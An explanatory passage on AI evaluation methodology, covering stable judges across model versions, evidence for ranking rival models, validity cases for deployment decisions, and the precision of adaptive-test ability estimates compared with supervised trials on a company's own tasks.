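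For tracking one model through development, a stable examiner matters more than an unbiased one, because an error that is the same for every version cancels out when versions are compared. The error won't be the same if a new version writes longer answers and the judge scores longer answers higher. The developer can check for this by having people grade a sample of answers from both versions. Making a change with a known effect, such as removing a tool the tested agent relies on, would show whether the test is sensitive enough.

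Ranking rival models requires evidence that the examiner treats model families alike. The gaps between models should be larger than the uncertainty in their scores, and independent examiners should rank the models in the same order. Many results from one source are weaker evidence than the same number from independent sources. In Costa's audit of public records of AI progress, 52 of 71 quantitative results came from a single testing programme, so they shared its tasks and methods.

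The decision to deploy a system needs the most evidence, because it depends on how often the system will fail in a particular workplace. *Validity, Reliability, and Transparency in Artificial Intelligence Regulation* (2026) proposes a written "validity case" for each important claim. The system's provider would supply evidence of its capabilities and limitations, and the organisation using it would have to show that the evidence applies to its own work.

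An ability estimate can also be too imprecise for this decision, even if everything else is sound. Suppose an estimate implies that an agent will succeed at 90% of a company's tasks. With a standard error of 0.3 and tasks that all have a discrimination of 1, the 95% interval runs from 83% to 94%. The company might accept an agent that fails 6% of its tasks but not one that fails 17%.

A supervised trial on 200 of the company's own tasks would give a similar interval, from 86% to 94% if the agent succeeded at 90% of them. The result wouldn't depend on the difficulty scale or the examiner's choice of questions, although people would still have to grade the work correctly. The company could use the adaptive test to choose which agents to try, then base its final decision on the trial.
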